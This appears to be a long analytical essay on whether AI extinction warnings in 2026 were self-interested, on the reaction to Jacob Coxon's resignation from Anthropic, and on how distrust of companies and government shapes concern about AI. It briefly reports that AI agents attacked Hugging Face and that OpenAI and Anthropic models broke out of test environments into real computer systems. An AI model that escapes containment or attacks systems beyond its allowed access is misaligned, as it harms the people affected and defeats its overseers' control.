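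The example of Ray and Dana suggests two testable predictions. The sacrifice should help most among people who had suspected the speaker of profiting from alarm. People who already think extinction is unlikely should become more suspicious of him than people who are already worried. If the sacrifice made him seem more sincere but did not change belief in the danger, the larger obstacle would be doubts about his judgment or about any claim that extreme.

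Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. If people's estimates of the risk typically vary by 30 points around the average, then detecting a 3-point difference between two groups with 80% reliability takes about

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 30^2}{3^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

people in each group, or some 6,300 for all four. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 for their tests of extinction headlines, so the cost is within reach of a university team.

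## Who says AI warnings are self-interested or political, and who believes it

No one has run that experiment, but politicians, rival companies and commentators constantly argue about the motives behind AI warnings. Critics accuse the people who warn of advertising their products, seeking rules that hurt competitors, serving a political side, or distracting from harm that AI already does. The accusers include socialists, conservatives, investors and the head of a company that has issued similar warnings. Evidence supports several of these accusations, though one that applies to a chief executive may not apply to an employee who has just quit.

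### Warnings as marketing

In April 2026, Sam Altman accused Dario Amodei of "fear-based marketing." According to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*, Amodei had repeated his prediction of a "serious employment crisis" just after Anthropic unveiled a model and let only a few partners use it because it was so powerful. Customers who heard both announcements might take the danger as a sign that the model was worth buying.

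It was odd for Altman to make this charge. He had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and in September 2026 he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. He also competes with Amodei for customers, so his accusation could have been marketing too.

It is easier to see how warnings could attract investors than customers. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* argues that if AI is immensely powerful and dangerous, perhaps only a few companies can build it safely, and those companies are worth a lot of money. It notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. It also quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who called the warnings partly fundraising and "probably a little part ego, too."

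The timing in September also looked convenient. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction*, pointed out that the subject had returned to the news just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock offering in June and might list its shares in mid-October at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion. OpenAI reportedly wanted a valuation of more than $1 trillion.

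But frightening people also carries risks for these companies. Only 26% of voters viewed AI positively in an NBC News poll that Axios cites, and several AI chief executives privately told Axios they feared a movement to ban AI by 2028. A warning can raise a company's share price by making its product sound powerful, but it can also lower the price by making new laws more likely, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

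The beliefs are older than the companies' sales. Benthall, who finds the warnings frustrating, grants that worry about existential risk helped motivate many of the founders, which makes it hard to argue that they invented the danger to sell software. They could still have commercial reasons for choosing when and how loudly to talk about it. The marketing accusation is fairly strong as an explanation of those choices, but it doesn't explain the beliefs well.

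Nolan notes that both companies will have to list their risks in a stock prospectus, perhaps including existential ones. Although companies can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, a warning about extinction would be weak evidence of what the executives think, because lawyers tend to list every conceivable danger to protect the company from lawsuits. Still, leaving it out would be odd for a company whose leaders talk about extinction on television.

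### Warnings as a bid for regulatory capture

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a talk that compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature." David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports. He said the company was mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that was damaging startups.

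The accusation that large AI companies warn about AI out of self-interest rests on an economic argument about fixed costs. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay for a safety audit that costs $5 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, but half the revenue of a startup that takes in $10 million. The large company might welcome such a law even if it thought AI was harmless.

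SB 53, the California law that Sacks and Anthropic were fighting over, is a poor example of regulation that helps a large company crush small ones. It requires only AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols. A $5 million cost would be less than 1% of revenue for any company the law covers, and startups would pay nothing. Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had withheld its support until the bill exempted all but the biggest developers.

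The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together. Outside evaluators would work inside each company to check that it was keeping its commitments. He named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a suitable evaluator. Sacks, who had left his White House job, told the companies to stop pretending they needed an antitrust exemption to "form a cartel." He also said METR was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

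The conservative commentator Erick Erickson developed the case that AI warnings are self-interested in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). He thought the best evidence was in Amodei's essay, which suggests that the US government mediate the companies' discussions "for antitrust reasons." Erickson read this as one of the two dominant companies asking Washington to approve an agreement among competitors.

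The request in that sentence doesn't show whether Anthropic wants to form a cartel or sincerely thinks everyone should slow down. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, whatever their reasons, so a company with either motive would need the government's permission.

Erickson's stronger point is that Amodei's essay asks for transparency and audits but does not mention product liability, which would make companies pay for the damage their systems do. Audits cost a large company little, while liability grows with the harm and could cost Anthropic a great deal. Liability could deter smaller accidents like the Hugging Face attack, which the essay cites as a reason to slow down, though Amodei might reply that it can't deter extinction because nobody would be left to sue. Critics have a fair reason to be suspicious when a company proposes only measures it can easily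 afford.

Erickson thinks the competitor with the most to lose is Meta, not a startup. Meta publishes models that anyone can download and run, and he puts them about four months behind the best closed ones. A federal approval process could keep Meta's models behind. This is plausible even if nobody intends it, since a rule written sincerely for safety could have the same effect.

Capture more often concerns researchers for the opposite reason. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. They described several ways companies get such results:

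| Channel of influence | Experts who raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of the information officials receive | 9 |
| Status: officials defer to people they admire | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Public alarm could aid capture through the first of these channels, because officials who are thinking about superintelligence may ask fewer questions about copyright or privacy. Most of the other channels don't require frightening the public. For example, an official who relies on a company's engineers to explain its technology may come to share their view of it. Interviews with 17 experts can show what they believe about capture but can't establish how often each method works. Still, they suggest that critics who look for capture only behind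 public warnings will miss much of it.

### Warnings as politics

Sacks also accused Anthropic of partisanship, saying its real agenda was to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states like California. When Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys," Sacks replied that praise from an enemy of President Trump was all anyone needed to know. By that standard, people can judge an AI company solely by who praises it.

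Amodei answered that he had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and attended an energy summit with him, and that several studies had found his company's models no more politically biased than others. 404 Media thought this denial of hidden motives was really meant to calm investors.

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, a commentator in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, cited a count of 22 governors and members of Congress who had responded by calling for regulation. Only three were Republicans: Ted Cruz, Anna Luna and Nathaniel Moran. He took this as a sign that Democrats wanted to control the AI industry. In the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) instead called the response "bipartisan," based on Cruz and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats. Both descriptions are defensible, because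 the response leaned heavily toward Democrats but included Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell" and had no obvious reason to help them.

Some conservatives suspect a foreign power of stirring up opposition to AI. Johnson (2026), in *Notorious, China-Based American Mogul Is Running Shadowy Influence Campaign*, alleges that an American in Shanghai who works closely with the Chinese Communist Party uses a network of nonprofits to encourage opposition to AI and data centers in the United States. If that is right, the campaign makes some of the opposition louder, though the complaints it amplifies may still be true. The campaign would not explain why opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local votes in November, in towns where people complained about electricity and water.

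### Warnings as a distraction

Critics on the left often accept, as Richard Seymour does, that people who warn of extinction are sincere, but object that the warnings suit AI companies because they draw attention away from present harms.

Benthall puts a related objection in the language of risk analysis, where a risk is the product of three things:

$$R = H \times E \times V$$

Here $H$ is the hazard, $E$ is whatever the hazard could damage, and $V$ is how vulnerable that thing is. People who warn of extinction include all future human life in $E$, which makes it so large that even a tiny chance of disaster produces a huge risk. The argument then depends almost entirely on how well someone can specify the hazard. Benthall replies that other, more mundane losses are far more likely, and that "AI" is too vague a term to serve as $H$.

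The objection that extinction warnings distract from immediate harms doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but there is little evidence that the public is distracted in this way. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction did not make people take immediate harms much less seriously. AI companies could still benefit if legislators spend their limited time on the wrong danger. Erickson, a conservative columnist, is bothered by the lack of a liability rule. Such a rule would mostly help people whom AI harms today, so Erickson's position on this point is close to the left's.

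Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, fears that people who want faster development will now dismiss every safety measure as the product of "doomers," including the measures he supports. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes seriously the chance that AI will help people attack infrastructure or use biological weapons.

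### The same charge against people who play down the risk

People who tell the public not to worry about AI can also be self-interested. 404 Media wrote that many critics of the AI industry would agree with Sacks about Anthropic's self-interest, but that the argument would be more compelling from someone else. It said Sacks and Elon Musk had found that working directly for the president was a better way to bend AI rules in favor of their own companies and investments.

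Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that Americans' distrust of AI is helping China win at innovation. He may be right, but he also profits when people build data centers faster, because Nvidia sells the chips that fill them. His interest in reassuring people is easier to identify than Amodei's interest in scaring them, since reassurance helps a chipmaker with customers, investors and regulators.

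Few critics test both sides for self-interest. A commentator in The Daily Wire says that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI-related stocks. Khanna had called for a federal agency, certification of models before release, mandatory insurance and criminal penalties, which on the face of it goes against his interest as a shareholder. The commentator concluded that Khanna's concern was fake and that he wanted his party to control the industry. If Khanna had opposed regulation, the commentator could have cited the same stocks as the reason.

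### When a motive counts as evidence

A claim can be true even if the person making it gains from it. AI agents attacked Hugging Face whether or not mentioning the attack helps Anthropic's share price. The argument that a superintelligent system might be hard to control is equally good or bad whether a professor, a salesman or a senator makes it. Anyone who can examine the evidence should judge the claim on that and ignore the motive.

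A speaker's motives matter when listeners have to take their word. Coxon wrote that executives express more fear in private than they do to reporters. Nobody outside those conversations can check this, so it is reasonable to ask what he gains by saying it. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is similar. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post sympathetic to Coxon, calls the number "a belief, not a measurement." People who adopt it are relying on Hubinger's judgment.

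A speaker's motive is useful evidence only if it makes them more likely to say one thing than another. Critics who would have suspected Khanna whatever he said have learned nothing from his stocks. An oil company's denial of global warming is a better example of a motive that counts as evidence, because the company's interest clearly favored denial.

Whatever Amodei believes about extinction, legislators can also use his company's interests to decide which details of a proposed law to check, such as where the cutoff falls, who picks the evaluators and who pays for accidents. A legislator could think the danger is real, suspect Anthropic of wanting a convenient law, and write a stricter one.

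Some of the harshest critics take the concerns seriously even though they distrust the motives of those raising them. A commentator in The Daily Wire was certain that Coxon's resignation was "an op," but wrote that the concerns still deserved to be taken seriously, "even if they are being raised for less than benevolent reasons."

### How many people accept the accusation

In a Politico poll of 2,064 Americans from September 13 to 15, 26% thought AI leaders were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt, Landymore reports. The margin of error on that figure is about two points.

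Landymore concludes that the skeptics are a "loud minority" and that the public is mostly "buying what AI leaders are saying." The second conclusion goes too far, because the other 74% would include anyone who was unsure or who suspected a motive other than marketing. Ellen, the bus driver, could distrust Amodei because she suspects him of seeking regulatory capture, and still not call his warnings a marketing stunt.

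The poll also asked about AI leaders as a group. A person can think that Altman's warnings are advertising and that Coxon, who had left the industry, is sincere, so suspicion of executives doesn't imply suspicion of everyone who warns about AI.

In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% of Americans saw that risk and did not call the warnings a stunt, even if the 63% included all of the 26% who called them a marketing stunt. The true share is probably larger, because people who think the danger is tiny have more reason to look for another explanation of the warnings. But only 22% saw a very small risk or none, so at least a few of those who suspected marketing must have been unsure about the danger or thought it was real.

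That last group is relevant to both claims about distrust. If most people who call the warnings marketing also see little danger, suspicion and disbelief go together, as the second claim predicts. If many of them see a serious danger anyway, suspicion of the companies may be adding to their fear. A table comparing the two answers would show which is more common, and a breakdown by party would show whether Trump's supporters were more likely to call the warnings a stunt after he began his hoax posts on the poll's second day.

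Poll respondents might also accept an accusation they would never have thought of themselves. Few voters named AI as their most important issue unprompted, though most called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor when asked directly. Suspicion of motives could also be less common when the poll doesn't suggest it. A pollster could find out by asking an open-ended question, such as "Why do you think the heads of AI companies say their products are dangerous?", and seeing how many people mention money and how many say the warnings are true.

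### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon's case is a good test of these accusations because he seemed to have removed the most obvious motive. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive about his resignation from Anthropic shortly before 8 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday, September 8, and he posted a seven-part thread on X about 18 minutes later.

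He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives." He said that OpenAI staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," while people at Anthropic understood the danger but raced anyway because they believed no one else would act responsibly. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, and he urged other researchers to demand different conditions.

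He also wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Anticipating the accusation that this was marketing, he added, "This is not a marketing stunt." *‘Gambling with our lives’*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026), includes both his denial and the skeptics' view that companies talk about the threat to make their products "seem all-powerful."

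The next day he told Axios' *Scoop* that he had left after four months, and that Anthropic employees must stay six months before they receive any of their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Most earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first and presumably kept their stock.

Leaving Anthropic was a good but incomplete costly signal, because Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. Those shares could gain value if his warning made all AI companies look more powerful, but they would probably lose value if Congress adopted the ban he suggested. On balance, his proposals seem more likely to cost him money than to make him any, but the commentator in The Daily Wire was right that his departure doesn't show how much he still has at stake.

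Fame may also benefit the person giving a warning. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reported that Coxon had told Wired he might next write independent commentary or work for an auditing or regulatory body, and remarked that he surely had more choices than the week before. But he could not have counted on that, because most people who resign with a warning don't become famous.

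Critics also doubted Coxon because he had spent so little time at Anthropic. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who replied that he was surprised Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job." *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026) also gives six weeks. paddo gives both four months and a starting date in July, which can't both be right. Coxon's own account is at least consistent, since he says he has served four of the six months that Anthropic requires and has two left.

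Some coverage made him sound more experienced at Anthropic than he was. He had written that he spent three years at "both OpenAI and Anthropic," but nearly all of that time was at OpenAI. Fortune's headline on the Associated Press story said he had quit over what he saw in three years "at the lab." The Daily Wire complained that the Journal did not mention how new he was to Anthropic until the tenth paragraph. Readers who later learned this had some reason to feel misled, though most of his claims concerned the industry, where he had worked for three years.

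Current employees then backed Coxon. Hubinger wrote, "Jacob is correct here," and said Anthropic had no plan clearly on track to make superintelligence safe. He also said the risk from present models was low, which drew less attention. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Their colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate." OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the moment called for "extreme caution." On September 13, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

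paddo points out how limited Amodei's agreement was. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Agreeing about the danger cost Amodei little, and he could keep building.

These replies are strong evidence for one of Coxon's claims, that people building AI believe it could kill everyone. They are weaker evidence that it will, because Hubinger, Marks and Coxon worked at the same company, read the same research and talked to each other, so their opinions are not independent. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the extinction claim preposterous and says that Coxon has been "huffing the fumes" of lab culture. Lambert thinks Coxon is acting "genuinely and with good intentions" but that people at the leading companies work with "a religious energy" that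 distorts their forecasts. Both critics accuse Coxon of what Eagly and colleagues called knowledge bias, not of lying.

Researchers outside those companies offer a partial check on whether the warnings are self-interested. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question mentioned losing control of it. Nolan calls the second figure close to Hubinger's, but Hubinger's estimate is considerably more alarming because it covers only the next ten years, while the survey set no deadline. The survey still shows that the worry was common among researchers before ChatGPT existed and long before there were plans for a stock offering based on it.

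### Whether someone organized the reaction

Some commentators accepted that Coxon believed what he wrote but still suspected a campaign. Others thought he was part of one. Their evidence is mostly about the first half hour.

Besides the Journal's early story, critics pointed to three advocates who shared Coxon's thread with comments within 15 minutes. They worked for Encode AI, the AI Policy Network and the AI Futures Project, which all want stricter AI rules. Parker Thayer, a researcher who investigated the thread, found that these groups or their affiliates had received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Jaan Tallinn on his donations. Tallinn, who helped create Skype, is an early investor in Anthropic. Erickson adds that Coxon received a scholarship in 2022 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another early Anthropic investor. Erickson says the people who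 own Anthropic also fund the movement that wants to regulate it.

Thayer asked what the odds were that the first three advocates to comment would share a donor. They were probably quite high, because people who work on AI safety full time are the most likely to notice such a post and comment first, and a few wealthy donors fund much of that work. A shared donor would have been suspicious among three random X users, but these three followed the subject as part of their jobs.

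The overlap between Anthropic's investors and safety donors also has an innocent explanation. Someone who believes AI is dangerous may both fund advocates and invest in the company that seems most careful. This creates a conflict of interest, because rules that the advocates win could raise the value of the investor's shares. But Tallinn was funding research on existential risk years before Anthropic existed, so it is unlikely that he funded advocates to promote his investment.

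The Daily Wire's commentator went further and suggested that Anthropic had "deployed" Coxon because it was falling behind OpenAI, which had just released GPT-6 Astra. He cited a report by Brian Chau that Coxon's photograph appeared on the website of Newspeak, a British organization that Chau linked to influence campaigns. Although the photograph shows some connection to Newspeak, it doesn't establish that Coxon was working for anyone in September.

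The theory also fits poorly with what Coxon asked for. A ban on improving models would have kept Anthropic in second place. Regulation would not easily remove OpenAI either, because OpenAI can afford any audit that Anthropic can. If Anthropic wanted to use the law against a competitor, smaller companies and publishers of open models would be better targets, but Coxon's thread was about the two biggest companies. Pachocki, who works for OpenAI, the supposed victim, responded by calling for caution.

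Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had coordinated his resignation with any third party, and Coxon said no. But he had obviously arranged something with the Journal. paddo describes this as an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees when to publish it. Lambert suspects, without offering proof, that Coxon also told safety advocates in advance and asked them to spread the word. That would be normal practice but hard to reconcile with his answer to Baier. Lambert calls the episode "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign.

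Suspicion also came from outside the right. Émile Torres, a longtime critic of the AI safety movement, wrote in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026) of an apparent "coordinated effort" to publicize the resignation. Some planning does seem likely, but it would mean that Coxon wanted people to hear him, as nearly everyone who gives a newspaper interview does.

### Why the posts spread so far

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by September 13. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million in two days. The same person can view a post on X more than once, so these figures don't show how many people saw each post. About 790,000 accounts liked Coxon's post, or one for every 214 views.

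Planning can explain why the post started quickly, but not why it spread 28 times as far as Leike's. Advocacy groups want every such warning to spread, yet earlier ones didn't spread as far. Lambert thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, knew this one would. The commentator in The Daily Wire took the success of a nearly unused account as a sign that "very powerful people" wanted the post to go viral, but he didn't say how they could have made that happen. Erickson cites Thayer's finding that 76% of a sample of 3,500 reposting accounts were foreign. Since most of X's users live outside the United States, that figure means little without the same figure for other viral posts to compare it with.

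Coxon told Wired that the attention he drew was "basically a question of timing." Over the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, so his warning no longer sounded entirely hypothetical. This fits the focus groups in which the Hugging Face story made conservatives more receptive. But timing can't be the whole explanation. In July, after the first of these incidents, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the government to support tools for slowing AI development. That letter drew far less attention than Coxon, who is 27.

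paddo credits the replies from current employees, which turned one man's claim into something closer to a confession by the industry. The July letter is a problem for this explanation too, since it already had insiders agreeing with each other in public. But a letter about "deliberately pacing" development is dull reading. Hubinger's statement that "AI could kill all humans" is not, and it came as a reply to a story that people were already following. The replies probably helped keep the story going after the first night.

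Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centers had already made the audience receptive. Sharma resigned in February, just as majorities were turning against data centers, and by September 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. The timing fits this explanation, but the link is weak. Opposition to data centers rose sharply in early 2026 while views of AI barely moved, and people with high electric bills have no particular reason to share a post about extinction. If Thayer's sample is representative, most of the people who reposted the thread were not Americans and had no vote on American data centers.

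Luck may explain more than any of these. Lichtenberg describes an *availability cascade*, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so more of them repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more right than Leike or Sharma.

Chance can help decide what becomes popular. In a 2006 experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let 14,341 people listen to unknown songs online and download the ones they liked. They divided some participants into eight separate groups, in which people could see what others in their group had downloaded. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could become a hit in one group and flop in another. The hits were also bigger than when people chose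 without seeing one another's choices. If warnings about AI spread in a similar way, the summer's incidents made it likely that some warning would get wide attention in the autumn, and small accidents on the night of September 8 helped make it Coxon's.

X's hourly records could settle part of the argument. They would show whether the post took off before or after the advocates shared it and Hubinger replied, and how many views came from X's recommendation system rather than from people sharing it.

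## How distrust of companies and government raises concern about AI

Ellen, the bus driver, can't test an AI model the way she can test her brakes, so her worry about AI may depend more on how much she trusts the companies that build it and the officials who supervise them than on warnings like Coxon's.

### Judging the managers instead of the technology

Psychologists studying older technologies developed the idea that distrust of companies and government raises concern about a technology. Most people know too little about gene technology to assess its risks directly, so they rely on sources they trust, as Siegrist argued in *Poorer European Countries are Less Concerned about Biotechnology than Richer Countries* (2001).

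The harm an AI model does depends partly on how well its developer tests it and whether a regulator can stop a bad release. Someone who fears AI because she distrusts developers and regulators may therefore be reasoning well.

In *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits*, Siegrist (2000) used survey data from 1,001 Swiss adults to test a model of how trust affects acceptance of gene technology. People who trusted the institutions using gene technology saw more benefit and less risk in it, and those two judgments predicted whether they accepted it. The model fitted the data very well. But women reported more trust than men and still accepted gene technology less, so something besides trust must also have affected acceptance.

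If people use trust to make up for missing knowledge, trust should matter less when they know the subject. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 people to rate 25 technologies and activities. Trust in the authorities was correlated with lower perceived risk for hazards that people knew little about, but not for familiar ones. By that logic, Ellen's distrust should affect her fear of extinction more than her worry about electricity prices, because she can see what she pays for electricity on her own bill.

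In a much larger study, *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) asked 1,070 students and online workers the same questions about 33 hazards, which did not include AI. Trust again went with lower perceived risk, but this time the link was slightly stronger for hazards that people felt they knew well.

Pauer and colleagues then looked for another explanation and found that trust mattered more when people felt they had too little control over a hazard. AI fits that description, since few people feel they can control it. But the difference was small, and the researchers had not committed to this analysis in advance. Trust may plausibly matter most for risks people can't check, but the evidence is weaker than it looked in 2000.

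### Why trust may be easier to lose than to gain

In a study reported in 1993, the psychologist Paul Slovic asked students how 45 imagined news events about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it, which Slovic called the *asymmetry principle*. One reason he gave is that a failure is a definite event, while safe operation is a long series of days on which nothing happens. An AI company may likewise get no credit for years of safe models and then lose people's trust over one attack.

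Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, found the same pattern among 396 Britons who considered news about genetically modified (GM) food. Most Britons already opposed GM food, though, so bad news may have affected them more because it confirmed what they thought. People with clear views mostly interpreted events to fit those views, and bad news outweighed good news only among people in the middle. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which covers the same asymmetry in two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, also found that people's reactions depended on how much they already trusted the industry.

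In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose gradually for two years, then fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. That was still somewhat higher than in 2023, so trust has not collapsed in the way the asymmetry principle might suggest.

The British respondents also indicated that keeping their trust would depend especially on labeling GM products, consulting the public, having a test that detects GM ingredients, and making biotechnology companies liable for damage. Erick Erickson found liability missing from Amodei's proposals for AI.

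### Whether distrust causes fear or expresses it

People may distrust a technology's regulators because they already dislike the technology. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, used three sets of British data on GM food to compare this explanation with the reverse, that trust shapes people's views of the technology. They concluded that trust reflected how acceptable people found GM food rather than causing it. People's general good or bad feeling about GM food accounted for much of the overlap between their answers on risk, benefit and trust.

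If the same is true of AI, a poll on trust in AI companies is partly a second measure of how much people dislike AI. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of the field, Siegrist (2021) acknowledges that most studies are surveys, which reveal little about causes, and concludes that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group.

A better test would change people's trust while leaving the technology alone. The change of president in January 2025 came close, because control of the federal regulators passed from one party to the other while Democrats and Republicans faced the same AI models. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives the share of each party with little or no confidence before and after:

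| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The partisan gap in concern about AI reversed between 2023 and 2026, with Democrats becoming more worried than Republicans, as would be expected if distrust raises concern.

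This is the best evidence that distrust comes before concern about AI, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. After taking office, Trump also revoked Joe Biden's order on AI oversight and praised the industry. Democrats could have become more worried because the rules had changed, or because they dislike Trump and he liked AI.

### How much people trust companies, regulators and the press

The party figures come from a survey of 5,119 adults on February 17–23, 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, published the full range of answers:

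| Confidence | Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Government to regulate AI effectively |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 8% | 5% |
| Some | 25% | 20% |
| Not too much | 38% | 41% |
| None | 21% | 26% |
| Not sure | 6% | 7% |

Americans have even less confidence in regulators than in companies. The share with little or no confidence in the government rose from 62% in 2024 to 67%. The share with little or no confidence in companies was 59% both times, even though the two parties moved in opposite directions.

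Gallup's 27% is similar to the 33% who gave companies at least "some" confidence in the Pew survey, although Gallup asked about any business that uses AI. Trust fell most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Republicans were still the most trusting party at 35%, down from 41% in 2025. Pew's figures suggest Republicans had become more confident in companies, but Pew did not ask in 2025, so Republican trust could have risen after the election and then fallen.

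Neither report gives a figure for trust in news coverage of AI. In a September 2025 Gallup poll about news in general, 28% of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly, the lowest figure since Gallup began asking in the 1970s. Most people hear both a company's assurances and its critics through the press, so someone who distrusts the company, the critics and the press has no trusted source to help her decide who is right.

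Ngaire Woods, an Oxford professor who heads a school of government, blames distrust of government for much of Americans' unease about AI. In a 2026 column in The Manila Times, she cites the Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey in which 39% of Americans trusted their government to do what is right. At least half of people in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden trusted theirs, and people in those countries are far more excited about AI.

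Four countries chosen as examples are weak evidence, because countries differ in many ways besides trust. Siegrist's 2001 study found that people in richer European countries tended to see more risk in GM food. Newspapers in those countries also ran a larger share of articles that mentioned only the risks of biotechnology. Wealth or news coverage could therefore produce a pattern like the one Woods describes even if trust had no effect. But Sweden and South Korea are rich, so wealth can't be the whole explanation.

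### Trust and concern in the same people

Researchers need to measure distrust of institutions and worry about AI in the same respondents to learn whether the people who distrust institutions are the ones who worry. Comparing countries or parties can't show this.

In the study by Pauer and colleagues, the correlation between a person's average trust in authorities and the average risk they saw was −0.22. Trust varied by about 1 point from person to person and perceived risk by about 0.79 points, both on seven-point scales, so the size of the relation is

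$$-0.22 \times \frac{0.79}{1.00} \approx -0.17$$

People who trusted the authorities one point more saw about 0.17 points less risk on average. Trust accounted for only about 5% of the differences in perceived risk between people (0.22 squared), so many people who trusted the authorities still worried, and many who distrusted them did not.

In Taiwan, people with low trust in government and business also had low trust in AI, according to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*. It also cites cross-national research in which people with little confidence in national institutions tended to be skeptical of AI.

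Distrust of companies and distrust of government can have opposite effects on support for restricting AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support slowing or banning advanced AI, while people who trusted the government were more inclined to. Someone who distrusts both may want strict rules for the companies but doubt that the government would enforce them. The public's low confidence in regulators may therefore reduce support for regulation even as it adds to worry about AI.

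In the largest study, trust was a secondary predictor of opinion on AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries who had said whether AI was good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favorable answer, and it was among the leading predictors in every country. Trust also helped to predict answers, but the kind of trust that mattered varied by country.

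Distrust can even make AI more attractive. Flanders and Nungsari distinguish a "stewardship" route, in which people accept AI because they trust institutions to manage it, from a "substitution" route, in which people welcome AI because they distrust the humans it would replace. For example, someone who thinks local officials take bribes might prefer to have software review her permit application. Flanders and Nungsari cite Molina and Sundar's research on content moderation, which found that distrust of humans can increase trust in AI. The World Values Survey had no question about whether people wanted AI to replace anyone, so it can't show how common the substitution route is.

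### The dispute over what soured the public

By August 2026, some people in the industry were blaming executives like Amodei for turning the public against AI. Amodei agreed that the public had a negative view but denied that warnings were the main cause. In a reply quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back decades. He wrote that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of always finding "some new way to screw them over." He also wrote that people think the promise that AI will cure cancer is deceptive, and that "actually curing cancer" would work but a cheerful marketing campaign would not.

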